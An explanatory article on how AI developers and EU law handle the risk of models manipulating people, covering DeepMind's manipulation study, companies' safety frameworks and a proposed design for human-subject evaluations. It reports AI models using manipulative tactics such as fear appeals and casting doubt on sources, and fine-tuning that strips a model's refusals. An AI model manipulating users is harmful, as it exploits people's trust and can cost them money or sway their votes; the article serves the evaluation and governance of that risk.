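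Conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt changed beliefs less often, while those that maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media changed them more often. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. The judge's accuracy was also 94.8% on clear examples but only 57.3% on a set of difficult ones, and such errors would make any real link between tactics and outcomes look weaker.

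Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in only five of twelve. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test in one region may not apply to another. That is sensible, but these comparisons combined people who had talked to the chatbot with people who had read the cards. They show that Indian participants were, for example, readier to commit money to a supplement, but not that AI manipulates them more easily.

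The study tested one model in short text conversations with little at stake and measured the results immediately afterwards. It didn't include a version trained to persuade. DeepMind has published the materials so that others can repeat the experiment. King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company plans to study audio, video and models that can act on their own.

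### What companies test, and why

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. In the current version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm can reasonably be expected.

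DeepMind calls this level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. It recommends lighter security than for models that could automate AI research, because it thinks manipulation would cause harm more slowly and society could defend itself.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's own tests, in which 610 people in the UK either read cards or talked to a model told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Gemini 3 Pro used such tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. Outside testers, who measured what the model would write rather than its effect on people, sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found few overtly harmful replies.

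Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes of belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. This was below the company's alert threshold, which is meant to warn before a model reaches the critical level, but the card doesn't state what odds ratio would trigger an alert. A month later, Akbulut and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro in finance, so the "maximum" depends on which domains and people a test includes. By October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had a full chapter on manipulation, with sections on threat models, elicitation and independent testing.

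DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release, but reassesses later versions only if they seem meaningfully more capable. It judges this from features such as size and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run lighter versions of its risk tests. An update like the one that made GPT-4o more persuasive, with no apparent increase in size, might not trigger a new test with people.

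OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. The early version of its Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four risks to track. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model's written persuasion as borderline medium risk. The model's messages were no more persuasive than human ones overall, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve cases. OpenAI also ran the r/ChangeMyView comparison that Linch cites.

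OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI now tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI doesn't say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. It most plausibly fails the last, since a chatbot's effect on opinions mostly fades within months and other people can answer its arguments. But nobody can take back a vote cast the day after a conversation, or easily recover money sent to a fraudster. Being hard to measure would be a weaker reason to exclude persuasion, because many experiments have now measured it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, strongly objects to dropping the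 category.

Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised an equally important change in the same framework, which no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI's limits on campaigning can stop a customer who openly breaks its rules, but they don't measure how persuasive a tuned model could become.

Anthropic gave a different reason for caution in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy. It acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. The company reports on related behaviour, including sycophancy and political even-handedness, in its system cards for models such as Claude Opus 4.5. These tests measure whether a model tends to flatter or take sides, but not how many people it could persuade if told to.

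Outside tests of propensity have similar limits. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the safety organisation FAR.AI found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of clearly harmful ideas, while Gemini had become worse. In August 2025, even the most cautious model in its tests tried in about a quarter of cases. Refusal is a useful safeguard while a company controls access to the model, but further training can remove it, as in the study that trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing.

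Other developers also treat manipulation as a risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities it assesses, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory made persuasion and manipulation one of seven areas in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). But developers use different tests and thresholds, so their "low" results can't be compared directly.

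### Which systems does European law cover?

The European Union regulates large general-purpose models and large online platforms separately. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how and lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must always consider. OpenAI has signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation for Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

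The threshold would miss many specialist persuaders. Consider the 8-billion-parameter Llama that reached the level of an older GPT-4o. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

That is about 7% of the threshold. The 405-billion-parameter version took about 51 times as much computation, which puts it well above the line.

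Training a model to persuade adds very little to its total training computation. If a campaign trained the small model on 50,000 conversations of 3,000 tokens each, the same formula gives about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one hundred-thousandth of the original training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would first need to know that the model was unusually persuasive.

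Other parts of the AI Act apply based on how a system is used, not its size. Article 5 bans certain manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only where significant harm occurs or is likely. A regulator would struggle to prove this for a chatbot that influences many people slightly. The Act also treats systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which could cover a small campaign chatbot. The duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

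Feed rankers come mainly under the Digital Services Act. Each year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and consider how their recommendation systems contribute to them. They must also reduce those risks, pay for independent audits, offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and give approved researchers access to data.

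| System | AI Act duties for systemic-risk models | Digital Services Act duties for very large services | AI Act ban on harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small persuasion-tuned model | Usually no | No, unless it is part of such a service | Only if significant harm is likely |
| Feed ranker on a very large platform | Usually no | Yes | Only if significant harm is likely |
| Frontier chatbot | Yes | Only if the Commission designates the service | Only if significant harm is likely |

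European law therefore gives the most attention to the largest models and the largest channels. That is reasonable if either size or reach is necessary for serious harm. It works less well for a small tuned model that sends private messages, because such a model may be missing from both developers' risk reports and platforms' audits. Its reach would usually be small, since few people answer unexpected texts, but a fraudster needs only a few victims.

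Under the AI Act, the developer of a chatbot with a large audience can test its model in a laboratory without studying how memory, advertising or user ratings change its influence. The Digital Services Act covers such features, but lawmakers wrote it for platforms and search engines, and a chatbot that answers questions in private doesn't clearly fit either category.

### What a sound test would include

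Evaluators testing for misuse should include a model that someone has seriously tried to make persuasive. They can start with instructions, and DeepMind's framework also calls for extra software and computing power where appropriate. But they should also train the model on records of what changed people's minds, because a misuser could do the same. The European code calls for companies to match the effort that likely misusers would make, which arguably requires such training for any model that outsiders can fine-tune.

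Evaluators should report the tuned and untuned results side by side. If training adds ten points, controlling access to fine-tuning becomes an important safeguard. If it adds almost nothing, evaluators can rely more on tests of the released model, though they should check that a poor training method doesn't explain the small gain.

The experiment needs human participants, since simulated ones can give quite different results. When another AI played the participant in DeepMind's policy task, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies under explicit steering, more than twice the rate with real people. Simulations can't measure how many people would change their minds, but they are still useful for checking every update cheaply, and they let evaluators use more extreme instructions because nobody gets hurt.

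Testers should choose domains where people already use the model or where misuse would be profitable. A test on public policy alone would have missed the large effects in finance. Testers should also cover companionship and mental health, because users may trust a companion more than a stranger in an experiment. DeepMind names both as gaps in its study.

A chatbot can affect opinions and behaviour differently within a single domain. DeepMind's chatbot changed people's views on policy, but its effect on donations was not statistically significant. In finance, it changed people's beliefs and their willingness to stake money, but not the number who asked for professional advice. A test that measured only one of these outcomes could make the chatbot seem more or less influential than it is.

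DeepMind's design would benefit most from a better comparison. Comparing a chatbot with cards shows what it adds to a few paragraphs of one-sided text, but not whether it gives fraudsters or campaigns anything new, since they could already hire skilled people or buy advertising. A finance test could compare the chatbot with a trained salesperson and with an advertisement that a platform had optimised for investors. Every participant should face the same choice with the same amount of money, so that the results are in one unit.

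Follow-up testing matters because a lasting change of belief is more worrying than one that fades. In the contest with expert humans, most of the AI's effect faded. DeepMind couldn't have measured lasting change in the same way, because it told participants at the end that the products were fictitious and corrected any false impressions. Researchers could use real policies and accurate arguments for the follow-up group, and limit manipulative instructions to a group they debrief immediately.

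To test the deployed product, evaluators would randomly assign consenting users to different versions and measure their opinions, spending and wellbeing over several weeks. One group could use a version without memory or without training on user ratings, to show how much each feature contributes. Averages aren't enough, because a model may manipulate only a few susceptible users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. If such users make up 2% of the total, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them, so evaluators would need to recruit vulnerable people deliberately or search a much larger set of conversations.

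### Cost, ethics and misuse

Human tests are expensive compared with automated ones, but affordable for a company that trains frontier models. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, and evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting the 2.32 points that a reward model added to the Llamas' persuasive effect. By the rule of thumb used for campaign tests, they would need about 2,700 people per group. At a hypothetical $5 per person, comparing a tuned model with an untuned one would cost about $27,000. Repeating the test for three domains in each of three countries would bring the total to about $240,000.

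Smaller effects cost far more to detect. Testing the same nine combinations for the 0.63 points that the reward model added to leading closed models would take about 36,000 people per group and $3.3 million. Evaluators can reduce both by adjusting for people's initial opinions. They could also run simulated tests on every update and save the full experiment for major releases or updates that look unusually persuasive. A university or small developer might still need public funding or shared facilities.

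Ethics is a firmer limit, because researchers can't give people harmful medical advice or persuade them to lose their savings. Their experiments measure small, reversible choices instead, so the results may underestimate harm to someone in a crisis or overestimate influence over decisions that people take seriously. DeepMind's study had approval from an ethics committee with an independent chair, and participants had to watch a video explaining what had happened and pass a quiz on it. Hiding the test from participants, as the Reddit experiment did, would make it more realistic, but they wouldn't have consented to it.

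Product tests raise the same problem on a larger scale, although companies already run experiments to increase clicks and engagement. Evaluators can measure whether an existing feature changes users' opinions without exposing them to anything new, but they should avoid deliberately making a feature more manipulative unless participants have agreed and the stakes are low.

The most serious objection to testing a tuned model is that the tuning could itself produce tools for manipulation. A dataset of successful persuasive conversations would help a fraudster, and a trained model could leak. Companies can limit this risk by keeping the model and data in a secure environment, deleting the model afterwards, and publishing effect sizes without the training recipe. DeepMind's published materials are less sensitive because they let others measure manipulation without giving them a model trained for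 it.

Outsiders can't check a company's result if they don't know how hard it tried to make the model persuasive. A government institute or another trusted tester could train and test the model independently, then publish how much effort it made, how many people took part and how much the model influenced them. Withholding the test offers less protection for small open models, because anyone who wants to misuse one can run the same training without permission.
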